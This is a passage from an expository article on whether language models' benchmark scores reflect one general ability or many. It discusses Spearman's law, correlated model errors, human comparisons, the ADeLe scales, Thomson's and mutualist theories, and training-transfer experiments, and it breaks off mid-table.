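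*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports results for 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, split into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. On seven other tests, the first component explained 36.2% of the variance among the high scorers and 43.6% among the low scorers. It also explained less of the variance among high scorers when the children were split by spatial or numerical ability.

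This design avoids two of the problems with the AI comparisons. The analysis excluded the test used to form the groups, so the split did not force trade-offs among the other seven. The two halves of a bell curve also have the same spread, so range restriction should affect both groups about equally. By contrast, when Wang compared the top half of a leaderboard with the whole, only one group had a restricted range.

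The wider evidence mostly supports the law. Blum and Holling's *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis* (2017) combined 408 studies from 106 articles and found that correlations between tests fall as ability rises. A later systematic review, *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), covered 51 studies with 264,300 participants and found the same for children and adults. But the effect is small and easy to miss. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) notes that only slightly more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis directly confirmed the law.

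Measurement problems can also make the law appear to hold when it doesn't. Murray, Dixon and Johnson (2013), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, showed that modestly skewed test scores are enough to do this. They simulated abilities with the same structure at every level, and found that positive skew (a long tail of high scores) produced the effect and negative skew reversed it. Korneev and colleagues simulated 17,000 people with no real effect, kept the 12,218 whose general scores fell below a cutoff, and rescaled the results to a bell curve. The data then looked very much like data simulated with the law in effect.

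*Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) identified another reason that tests correlate more strongly among low scorers. Illness, low motivation or trouble with the language can lower a person's scores on every test. Using the wrong prompt format could do the same to a language model's scores.

An early AI study, *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024), found stronger correlations between basic abilities in larger models, the opposite of Spearman's law. It presented this as consistent with Spearman's general factor. However, it compared only two small, three medium and three large models, which is too few to establish a trend in either direction.

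### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Another way to look for convergence is to compare models' answers directly. Two models with the same score may fail on different questions or choose the same wrong answers.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair measure has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used

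$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate on four-option questions would agree on 81.3% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is 0.46. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. On both MMLU-Pro and BBH, κ was higher among more accurate models.

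In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. They used 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from HELM. The table shows what their regressions imply for two models from different companies.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers chosen at random | 13% | 33% |
| Both models one standard deviation below average accuracy | 39% | 52% |
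| Both average | 40% | 60% |
| Both one standard deviation above | 45% | 74% |

Even weak models give the same wrong answers far more often than they would by choosing at random. This overlap increases with accuracy, greatly on HELM but only slightly on Hugging Face.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of this increase. Suppose that two of 100 four-option questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and that models otherwise make independent mistakes. Two models that know the true answer 60% of the time would give the same answer on about 35% of the questions both were marked wrong on. For two models that know it 95% of the time, the figure would be about 87%, because most of those questions would be faulty ones that both had answered correctly.

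Differences in question difficulty also make models look alike. Suppose every model passes the same half of the questions and has an independent 20% chance of passing each of the rest. Two such models would each be 60% accurate and would be right or wrong together on 84% of questions, compared with the 52% expected from their accuracy alone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data with an item response model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But the correction can remove real similarity. When they fitted the item response model to OpenAI's models alone, those models no longer seemed alike, because the analysis treated any question they all failed as hard. Adding more varied models brought the similarity back. Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data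 cannot settle the matter, but that some shared structure remains among the Hugging Face models.

More recent work suggests that frontier models do share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, but at only 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open-weight one. The average correlation among six frontier judges was 0.44, which makes them worth about 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9 independent judges. This correlation was almost as high (0.41) on a safety data set where the frontier judges largely lost their accuracy advantage, so high accuracy alone does not explain it.

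Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 frontier models all failed the same six of 200 hard MMLU-Pro questions. The average pairwise correlation between their errors was 0.38, but a simple one-factor model would produce that many joint failures only with a correlation of 0.64. Six questions is a small number, and faulty answer keys could account for some of them.

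Shared mistakes do not necessarily lower dimensionality. A question that every model fails has no variance and adds nothing to the participation ratio, but mistakes shared by only one group of models can create an extra dimension that separates that group from the rest. Jo and colleagues found something like this when they described each Hugging Face model by two abilities. The models formed two clusters, which matched developers and model families better than they matched any difference between skills such as maths and reading. Models within a family can therefore become more alike while the full set of models still differs in several ways.

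## What appears when humans or unfamiliar tests are added

A model can be far better at some tasks than at others without raising the dimensionality of a score matrix. Dimensionality rises only if the pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs between models. In the invented table below, every model scores 50 points lower on visual puzzles than on knowledge.

| Test-taker | Knowledge | Coding | Puzzles |
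|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 20 |
| Model C | 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Model D | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Person E | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Person F | 75 | 65 | 90 |

Among the four models, every correlation between tests is 1, and so is the participation ratio. The analysis subtracts each benchmark's mean, which removes the models' shared weakness at puzzles. With the models' scores unchanged, adding the two people lowers the correlation between puzzles and each of the other tests to about 0 and raises the participation ratio to 1.8.

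A new test can have a similar effect without any people. Suppose the four models also take a memory test and score 50, 20, 20 and 50. These scores are uncorrelated with the other three columns, so the participation ratio for the models alone rises from 1 to 1.6.

The ADeLe Team, whose alternative to factor analysis is described below, object to factor analysis because of the same fact. If all the models of a generation have an ability, or all lack it, the ability explains none of the variance among them and a factor analysis will miss it. They also say it is inconsistent to describe language models' abilities as jagged while accepting that the models have only one to three underlying capabilities. But both can be true, as the invented table shows.

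Real AI systems are still much better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. From August to mid-October 2026, their estimated success rate was 79% on tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% on those that involved writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). This gap is not evidence for either one factor or many, because other companies' agents may have the same gap.

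OpenAI's figures by task length show that agents can improve across tasks while their performance stays uneven. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The gap between the two was 10 percentage points in March and 11 in October. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

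### People as test-takers

Epoch's one-axis index fits human scores poorly. Average people score 60% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, people who have or are pursuing doctorates in other fields score 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scores about 95%. Many models score lower on the puzzles than on the science questions, so no single scale can put people and models in the right order on both.

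In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, published a version with four abilities per test-taker. The test-takers are AI models and nine groups of people, which the Lab calls tiers, such as average people, skilled generalists, domain experts and committees of experts. Like Epoch's index, this version fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, but its curve starts at the level of random guessing. Each benchmark has a positive weight for each ability, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one.

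The Lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, WMDP, FrontierMath | Above every group |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | About level with skilled generalists |
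| Legacy question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Below people, but no recent model has scores |

The comparisons involving the science and legacy axes need care. The Lab notes that the science axis mostly rewards breadth of recall, and even chemists with doctorates score only 43% on the chemistry part of WMDP. The benchmarks that define the legacy axis most purely have scores only for models from mid-2024 or earlier, so that axis may partly reflect when developers stopped running certain tests rather than a separate ability.

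#### Why the fit needed extra assumptions

Only 6% of the cells in the Lab's table contain a score. The average test-taker has about six scores, which are used to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and benchmark weights fit such sparse data equally well. The human data make this ambiguity worse, because average people mostly took tests that are easy for humans, while experts mostly took hard ones.

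The Lab therefore assumed that domain experts are at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability, and that committees are at least as good as their members. It also assumed that each new release in a model family improves on the last, and by more after a longer gap. The data could override only the assumption about releases.

Without either assumption, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. Assuming only the ordering of people did not fix this, but with both assumptions all ten runs produced the same axes. When the Lab tried three axes instead of four, the runs again produced different axes. The assumptions are reasonable, but assuming that every new release improves pushes a family's abilities upwards together, so the fit is poor evidence on whether different abilities really rise together.

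Four of the ten runs still placed the human groups differently from the other six. On average, those four runs put people 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis, 1.6 units higher on the legacy axis and 0.7 units higher on fluid intelligence. They also moved 18 small or old models on the agentic axis. Both solutions explain the scores equally well, probably because people have very few scores on agentic tasks, so the fit can lower their agentic ability and make up for it on the other axes. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average person on fluid intelligence, so the data do not settle even that comparison.

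#### How much better do four axes predict?

The Lab compared its fits by estimating how well each would predict every score if that score were left out. It measured this by summing the log probability density that each fit gave to the true scores. The total for four axes was about 1,000 higher than for one (standard error 33) and 191 higher than for three (standard error 14).

That is strong evidence against a single axis for this table, but it does not show how many axes AI models alone would need. A single axis was bound to do badly here because the comparison includes people and the human-easy benchmarks that the Lab had dropped from its own one-axis index.

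The human scores cannot directly account for the whole gain, because there are only about 50 of them and each would have to become more than 100 million times as probable. But they could have a large indirect effect. A one-axis fit has to treat a human score far from the curve as noise, and the noise level applies to the whole benchmark, so the fit's predictions for AI models also become less precise. Some of the gain probably reflects differences among AI models, but all five fits that the Lab compared include the human scores.

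### Tests designed for people

New tests can also reveal differences that ordinary benchmarks miss. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which found a single factor on ten ordinary benchmarks, also introduced NeuroCognition, a set of three tests adapted from ones that psychologists give to people:

- Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid
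- a spatial working memory test, in which the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already known to be empty
- the Wisconsin card sorting test, in which the test-taker infers a matching rule from feedback and notices when the rule changes

The researchers gave ten models text and image versions of the NeuroCognition tests. The models' overall NeuroCognition scores correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 ordinary benchmarks, so the models ranked in mostly the same order even on tests from a very different tradition.

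The image version of Raven's matrices was an exception. It correlated at only 0.09 with the average of the ordinary benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles. This looks like a second dimension, and it resembles the Lab's fluid intelligence axis. However, both correlations are imprecise because they are based on so few models. The 95% interval is about −0.57 to 0.68 for the first, which used ten models, and 0.20 to 0.99 for the second, which used only the six with ARC-AGI-2 scores.

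Differences in model settings may also have contributed. The researchers turned off reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast on Raven's matrices because long reasoning used up their output limits and lowered their scores. This could change how models rank on the test even if their visual ability is the same.

Models differ more clearly from people. People averaged 81% on the image version of Raven's matrices in an earlier study, but nine people who took the text version averaged 43 to 44%. Models generally did better with text than with images. On the working memory test, the 11 human participants mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened. The models made mistakes even with a full record of their moves. Adding a text description to the images raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information about the boxes.

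The study also measured whether models and people found the same versions of the tests difficult. The typical correlation between two people was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people was also 0.79 and GPT-5's was 0.72, but those of the other eight models were near zero or negative. So the models did not all share one pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models, which could mean that stronger models are becoming more like people, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

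Some of the scores are also noisy, which can make a test appear to measure something new. On the easy image version of the memory test, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.38 across three identical runs.

### Scales fixed in advance

Another approach measures each model's abilities without comparing it with other models or humans. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which starts from what each question requires.

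The method has 18 scales. Eleven cover thinking skills such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, when the question does not require the ability, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of questions, its ratings correlated at 0.75 to 0.94 with the consensus of five people, depending on the scale.

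To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than natural science. They plot the model's success rate at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and take the level where the curve crosses 50% as the model's ability. For Llama-3.1-405B, 3,785 questions remained, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3.

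This number depends only on one model's answers, so it doesn't change when new models come out. It should also stay stable when the mix of questions changes. If someone added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, the model's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same. Most importantly, the method can detect a weakness that all models share. In the invented table, all four models would have low ability at puzzles, even though a factor analysis of their scores would find nothing unusual.

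Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 15 models from three families. Abilities on the knowledge scales depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason at length did better on logic, quantitative reasoning, abstraction and, more surprisingly, social understanding. This suggests that models can differ in at least two ways, so a small reasoning model and a large ordinary one could have similar average scores but opposite strengths.

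The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. The researchers trained a separate predictor for each model and measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. The ADeLe Team's published results average 82% for new questions from familiar tasks and 80% for questions from unfamiliar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, these predictors did better than ones trained directly on the text of the questions.

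#### Eighteen scales are not eighteen dimensions

Scales chosen in advance cannot show how many abilities vary independently. Every model is scored on 18 scales, but all 18 scores could rise and fall together from one model to the next, which would make the participation ratio 1.

Zhou and colleagues report that most of the scales have low or moderate correlations with one another, but these are correlations between the demands of questions. If few benchmark questions require both chemistry and social understanding, the two demands will have a low correlation, even if the models that are best at chemistry are also the best at social understanding.

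The ADeLe Team write that the initial choice of abilities is "not that relevant" as long as researchers then test which dimensions help predict each model's performance. That is a good defence of the scales as a practical tool, but it means that the number of scales, 18, is not an estimate of dimensionality.

The method for measuring abilities probably makes each model's abilities look too similar, which would distort an analysis of the 15 ability profiles as an ordinary score matrix. Suppose a question is rated 4 for both logic and mathematical knowledge. It counts towards both abilities because the ratings are equal. A model that knows the mathematics but reasons poorly will fail the question, which will lower its measured ability on both scales and make its measured profile flatter than its real one.

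The ratings are more informative about the benchmarks. Most of the 20 benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or social understanding. The ADeLe Team also compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with the ones their questions test. The best match was 40%, for SciBench, a set of university science problems. Nine of the 14 scored 0%. A battery of such benchmarks could easily miss a difference between models, no matter how many models were tested.

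### How large could the blind spot be?

Wang tries to answer this mathematically. In his theory, models differ in $D$ abilities, and each benchmark measures roughly one weighted combination of them, much as a shadow shows an object's width from one direction. A battery with an effective dimensionality of $d$ covers about $d$ directions out of $D$. If those directions were random, the battery would on average capture this share of all the variation in ability:

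$$\text{share captured} = \frac{d}{D}$$

Wang found a participation ratio of 4.8 for the stronger half of 295 models on a battery of 12 benchmarks. But nobody knows $D$, and Wang's three methods of estimating it gave values from 6 to 184, so the battery could capture anywhere from 80% to 3% of the variation. Benchmark designers also usually try to test abilities people care about, so they don't choose directions at random.

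Another theorem limits how much two models with nearly identical scores could still differ. In the directions that the battery covers, the largest possible difference is

$$\varepsilon + C R\, m^{-1/(d-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of benchmarks, $R$ is how far the models spread out, $\varepsilon$ is the measurement error, and $C$ is a factor that changes only slowly with $m$. Apart from measurement error, halving this limit takes about twice as many benchmarks when $d$ is 2, but 16 times as many when $d$ is 5. In the directions that the battery does not cover, the only limit is $2R$, the largest gap possible between any two models. That is true almost by definition, but it means that a low participation ratio can never rule out large differences in abilities that nobody has tested.

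The theory assumes that scores change almost linearly with ability and that a model's capabilities form a convex shape, one without dents. The linear approximation worked less well among the strongest models. Wang's estimates of ranking reliability also assume that untested abilities are independent of tested ones, which is doubtful because new benchmarks have usually correlated with old ones. In Wang's own data, even rankings from methods as different as accuracy benchmarks, human votes and AI judges had an average correlation of 0.75.

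Wang's most striking numbers are not informative. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, he calculates that models with the same scores could differ by 21.2 standardised units, 123 times the gap between the top two models. But he gives $R$ as 5.05, so no two models could differ by more than twice that, or 10.1. He also uses an angle of 2.10 radians between the benchmarks and the direction they cover worst, but his formula for that angle cannot give more than 1.57.

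He also split the 12 benchmarks at random into two sets of six, 500 times, and compared the rankings of the 148 strongest models. The top model differed between the two sets in 92% of the splits. This is weak evidence of hidden abilities, because noise alone would often reorder models with such close scores.

The paper also gives a method for choosing a smaller set of benchmarks, which adds one at a time, always picking the one that captures the most remaining variance. Seven of the 12 benchmarks were enough for 90% coverage, and MuSR, GSM8K, IFEval and MMLU were almost always among the first four chosen. Benchmarks chosen using models from one period kept at least 93% of their coverage in other periods. However, seven benchmarks chosen at random preserved the ranking of models about as well as seven chosen by this method.

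"Coverage" here means the share of variance in scores on those 12 benchmarks, so it doesn't measure abilities that none of them test. A single test could reach 90% coverage of 12 nearly identical vocabulary tests.

Wang also analysed 49 frontier models on a broader battery of 31 benchmarks, which included agentic, visual and writing tasks. The participation ratio was 7.1, compared with 4.8 for the 12-benchmark battery. More than half of that increase comes from the size of the battery, since 31 benchmarks with the same mean squared correlation as the original 12 would have a ratio of about 6.1. The mean squared correlation fell only from 0.14 to 0.11, so adding these kinds of tasks did not make frontier models look much more varied.

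## Why scores could share one factor without one underlying ability

Most batteries of capability benchmarks have a large first component, which could arise even if stronger models don't have more of some single ability. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether similar correlations in people's test scores reflect a single ability, and they have found several other mechanisms that would produce the same correlations.

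*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes factors that cause the measurements from factors that only summarise them. Several poor thermometers, read in different places, give correlated readings because temperature affects all of them. An economic index summarises many related numbers but doesn't cause any of them. Factor analysis can produce a single factor in both cases.

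Spearman thought of *g* as a single underlying quantity, something like temperature. He suggested that people differ in "mental energy", and later psychologists proposed processing speed, working memory and brain size. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) agree that these matter for intelligence but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*.

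### Thomson's many small elements

Thomson's alternative, which he first demonstrated with dice in 1916, needs no single cause. Suppose a mind contains 1,000 small elements, such as facts, habits and skills. People differ on each element, but someone who is strong on one is no more likely to be strong on another, so there is no general ability. Each test uses 500 random elements, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 500.

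Any two tests share about 250 elements. If each element has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 500 and the two tests have a covariance of 250, so their correlation is 250 / 500 = 0.5.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, gives the general formula. If tests $j$ and $k$ use fractions $p_j$ and $p_k$ of the $N$ elements, their expected correlation is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{p_j\,p_k\,N}{\sqrt{p_j N}\,\sqrt{p_k N}} = \sqrt{p_j}\,\sqrt{p_k}$$

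The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, exactly as Spearman's one-factor equation predicts. Each test's loading is the square root of the share of elements it uses. If six tests each used half the elements, the first component would account for 58% of the variance. *Measuring mental capacity* compares modern versions of the two theories and finds that they can't be told apart statistically, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

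Different test batteries would also agree closely under Thomson's model, so their agreement does not favour Spearman's. If each test used a random half of Thomson's elements, total scores on two separate batteries of twenty tests would correlate at 0.95.

AI benchmarks need more overlap than this. To produce the average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found, each benchmark would have to use about 73% of the elements. Elements that every model has mastered don't count, because they create no differences in scores. That is a lot of overlap for tests on such different subjects, though it is less surprising in Ilić and Gignac's battery, which was drawn mostly from one benchmark.

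The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to Thomson's theory that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, and that brain damage can impair one ability while sparing others. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and his co-authors doubt that the facts behind these objections are well established. Tredoux makes a more basic objection, that any element that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability, so Thomson assumed what he was supposed to explain.

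Tredoux has a point, since the total of all 1,000 elements would correlate with every test at 0.71. But that total is an index, not a single ability that could be improved. Two people could have the same total with strengths on completely different elements, and improving one element would not improve the others.

### Bottlenecks and mutual support

Thomson never said what the elements were. Process overlap theory, a modern relative of his idea, holds that test questions require both specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, and several separate processes for controlling attention. Many different tests use the attention processes, but no single process is necessary for every question. *What Is IQ?* concludes that IQ is an index of this kind and does not reflect a general ability.

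Strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in the other. If someone has a 50% chance of managing the attention part of a question and a 90% chance of managing the verbal part, their chance of answering correctly is 45%. Perfect verbal skill would raise it only to 50%.

*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) simulated 1,000 people, each with 200 independent processes, 50 of them for attention. Each verbal question used about 14 verbal and 6 attention processes, and each reasoning question used about 6 reasoning and 14 attention processes. A standard model with a general factor fitted the simulated scores almost perfectly, although the simulation contained no general ability.

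The simulation shows that the theory could work, but real data support it less. Three types of attention process each helped predict *g* in the simulation. When Conway and colleagues reanalysed three studies of real people, only one type did, which they attribute mostly to the earlier studies' methods.

Mutualism explains the correlations through development. In the 2006 paper, van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake, where clean water, plants and fish can all do well together because each helps the others. Similarly, a better memory helps a child learn better strategies, and those strategies make memory more efficient. In their model, each process $i$ has its own limit $K_i$, and these limits are unrelated to one another. With 16 processes and weak support between every pair, each process eventually settles at

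$$x_i = K_i + 0.05 \sum_{j \neq i} x_j$$

If every limit is 3, every process reaches 12. Raising one limit from 3 to 4 raises that process by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. These small effects on other processes add up to correlations of about 0.5 across people. A second simulation removed the mutual support and represented a common cause by making the limits correlate at 0.5. The correlations were about the same, and one factor fitted both sets of data.

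Better tests could distinguish mutualism from Thomson's theory. If tests correlate only because they share elements, tests that each isolate a different element should not correlate. Under mutualism they still would, because the abilities themselves have become correlated. Mutualism also predicts weak correlations early in development. One critic replied that *g* is stable from about the age of three, but van der Maas disputes that this counts against mutualism. The 2017 paper suggests that a common process, overlapping tests and mutual support may all contribute to intelligence.

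### The AI versions

Correlations between benchmarks come from differences between models, so any explanation must involve something that varies between models. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could make scores correlate without any shared mechanism. This explanation works only if models differ in how much they have learned from the text. The facts and techniques in the text would then act like Thomson's elements. Each benchmark would use many of them, and a model that had learned more would tend to score higher on every benchmark.

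The same condition applies to Krakauer's example of a real mechanism, the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use. A design that models share cannot by itself explain why some score higher than others.

Training compute varies hugely between models, and more of it tends to raise every score. That makes it a common cause of the scores, but it isn't an ability. Extra compute could improve one general ability or thousands of separate skills. Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises steadily with compute within a model family, which fits either possibility.

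Developers can also create a general factor by working on many skills at once. Krakauer points out that they train models with known benchmarks in mind, and that benchmark designers know what current models can do. Human intelligence testing has no such feedback loop.

### Epoch's two worlds

Epoch AI describes these possibilities as two worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, and when it rises, the model improves at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and improving each one takes completely different work. Developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

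AI history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict ordinary text began to beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

A simple calculation shows why benchmark scores can look the same in both worlds. Suppose that six benchmarks test unrelated skills, and that a model's score on each depends only on how much its developer spent on that skill. Some developers have more money, and each also has its own independent preferences among the skills. If differences in overall budget account for four times as much variance in spending as the preferences do, any two benchmarks correlate at

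$$\frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

The first component then captures 83% of the variance. In the deep world, where one underlying ability drives the scores, the same calculation applies with ability in place of budget and random noise in place of preferences, so the two worlds could produce identical score matrices.

However, changes in developers' preferences or budgets could weaken or eliminate the contingent factor. If developers' preferences became twice as strong, the correlation would fall to 0.5 and the first component's share to 58%. If all developers had the same budget, spending more on one skill would mean spending less on others, and the average correlation would be −0.2.

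Epoch takes "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make Claude exceptional at advanced maths. Such a specialised profile would be impossible in the deep world, taken literally. Epoch thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But a developer might buy training tasks for accounting and find that they also improve many other skills, so the spending alone doesn't settle the question.

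### Predictions that could separate the explanations

The explanations' predictions differ more clearly when developers change what they work on, or when someone introduces a test unlike any they have trained for. The table gives simplified versions of these predictions.

| Explanation | One developer concentrates on coding | Developers stop working on maths | A new and unusual test arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
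| One ability (deep world) | If the ability rises, every score rises | Maths keeps improving with the ability | Models rank in the usual order |
| Many small elements | Other tests gain if they use the same elements | Maths gains from elements learned elsewhere | Correlation depends on how many elements it shares with older tests |
| Overlapping processes | Other tests gain if a shared bottleneck improves | Maths improves until specialised skills hold it back | Usual order if the shared processes limit performance |
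| Mutual support | Gains spread from coding to other skills | Maths improves more slowly, with help from other skills | Weak correlation at first, then stronger as models learn the skill |
| Separate skills (contingent world) | Only coding improves | Maths stalls | No correlation until developers work on it |

The predictions about coding and maths concern changes in particular models, so a single leaderboard can't test them. A fall in the correlation between coding and maths scores wouldn't be enough evidence either, because range restriction can also cause it. Experiments that train a model on one skill can check more directly whether another improves.

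Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, then checking whether it correlates with general capability. Outsiders rarely know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, and a benchmark that became popular for this reason would tend to make the general factor look weaker than it is.

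The neuropsychological tests are close to what Epoch proposed. Models' overall ranking on them was much the same as usual, as we would expect in the deep world, but their ranking on the image version of Raven's matrices was not. Ten models are too few to settle the question.

Following a new benchmark over time might be more informative. If scores share one factor because developers train for many benchmarks at once, the new benchmark's correlation with the others should be weak at first and rise once developers start training for it. A very hard test could show the same pattern whatever the cause, because early scores near zero leave little room for models to differ. The best candidate would be a new test on which models already have a wide range of scores.

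### The case for one ability

The strongest argument for a common ability is that it predicts success on new tasks without a separate explanation for each one. Early language models improved at many tasks their developers had not individually trained them for, which is hard to explain if every skill must be trained separately.

Tredoux argues that one underlying ability could exist because problems that look different can often be converted into the same problem. He sees this in how AI systems translate information into a shared numerical form. A system that got better at these conversions would improve at many tasks at once. He also argues that assuming many unseen elements is no simpler than assuming one unseen ability.

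These arguments make a broad ability plausible, but they don't show that only one exists. A system could be good at converting problems into a common form and still lack the knowledge or visual skill to solve them.

Krakauer is sceptical of a single ability, but says the strongest evidence against a purely statistical factor is that benchmark scores still correlate positively among models released within a few months of one another. But models released together can still differ widely in compute and in their developers' budgets, and either difference would produce the same correlations even without a single underlying ability.

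### The case against it

Krakauer thinks that models have specialised since 2023, and that tools such as web search and code interpreters give them new ways to differ. He compares testing a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence without letting them write. He concludes that intelligence belongs to the whole system of model and tools, and that a single general factor will become less meaningful as tools spread.

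His data are too weak to show that this has happened, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect could also be temporary, because a tool creates a new dimension only while some models use it better than others. If every developer adopted the same code interpreter and trained its models to use it equally well, that dimension would disappear, even though all the models would be more capable.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that evaluators don't need the idea of intelligence at all. Overlapping task demands can explain why scores correlate, so assuming a real quantity called intelligence adds nothing useful. They propose to study generality instead, which they first define as a model's average performance over a wide range of tasks:

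$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is model $M$'s performance on task $t$, and $Q$ describes how often each kind of task occurs. This avoids any claim about what causes good performance, but someone still has to choose $Q$. If $Q$ were mostly programming tasks, a coding specialist would look general.

Because an average can hide important differences, Dhar and colleagues add a second measure based on how success changes with difficulty. This measure has a serious flaw because it can rate a more capable model as far less general. By their formula, a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder has a generality of about 3.5, while a model that solves every task up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only 0.11.

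Their main argument does not depend on that formula. Someone choosing a model for a known set of tasks can test it on those tasks without settling what intelligence is, but forecasting depends on why scores rise together. In the deep world, progress on today's benchmarks should carry over to tasks that nobody has tested or trained for. In the contingent world, Epoch expects capabilities to keep improving broadly only as long as developers can afford to work on all of them.

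## What training experiments show

A leaderboard compares different models, so a correlation between coding and maths scores could come from any difference between them, such as size, age or developer budget. A training experiment instead compares a model with a copy that has had extra training. If that training was only on coding and the copy also gets better at maths, neither size nor budget can explain the improvement.

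Even partial transfer between subjects can produce a strong correlation. Suppose that developers decide independently how much to train on coding ($s$) and maths ($t$), and that training on one subject improves the other by a fraction $k$ of the direct gain. Coding scores are then $s + kt$ and maths scores are $t + ks$. If $s$ and $t$ vary equally between developers, the two scores correlate at

$$r = \frac{2k}{1 + k^2}$$

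The correlation is 0 with no transfer, as in Epoch's "contingent" world, and 1 with full transfer, as in the "deep" world. In between, it is 0.2 when $k$ is 0.1 and already 0.8 when $k$ is 0.5, so the size of the transfer matters more than whether there is any.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested whether models differ mainly in how well their training prepared them for particular benchmarks. They first tested 61 freely downloadable models from six families, as released, on 24 benchmarks that each come with at least 1,000 training questions. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, 1,464 copies in total. Each copy got a short round of extra training on its benchmark's training questions and was tested on different questions.

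They measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the average pair of benchmarks went from agreeing on about 76% of model pairs to about 88%. Agreement increased for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

| | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
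|---|---|---|
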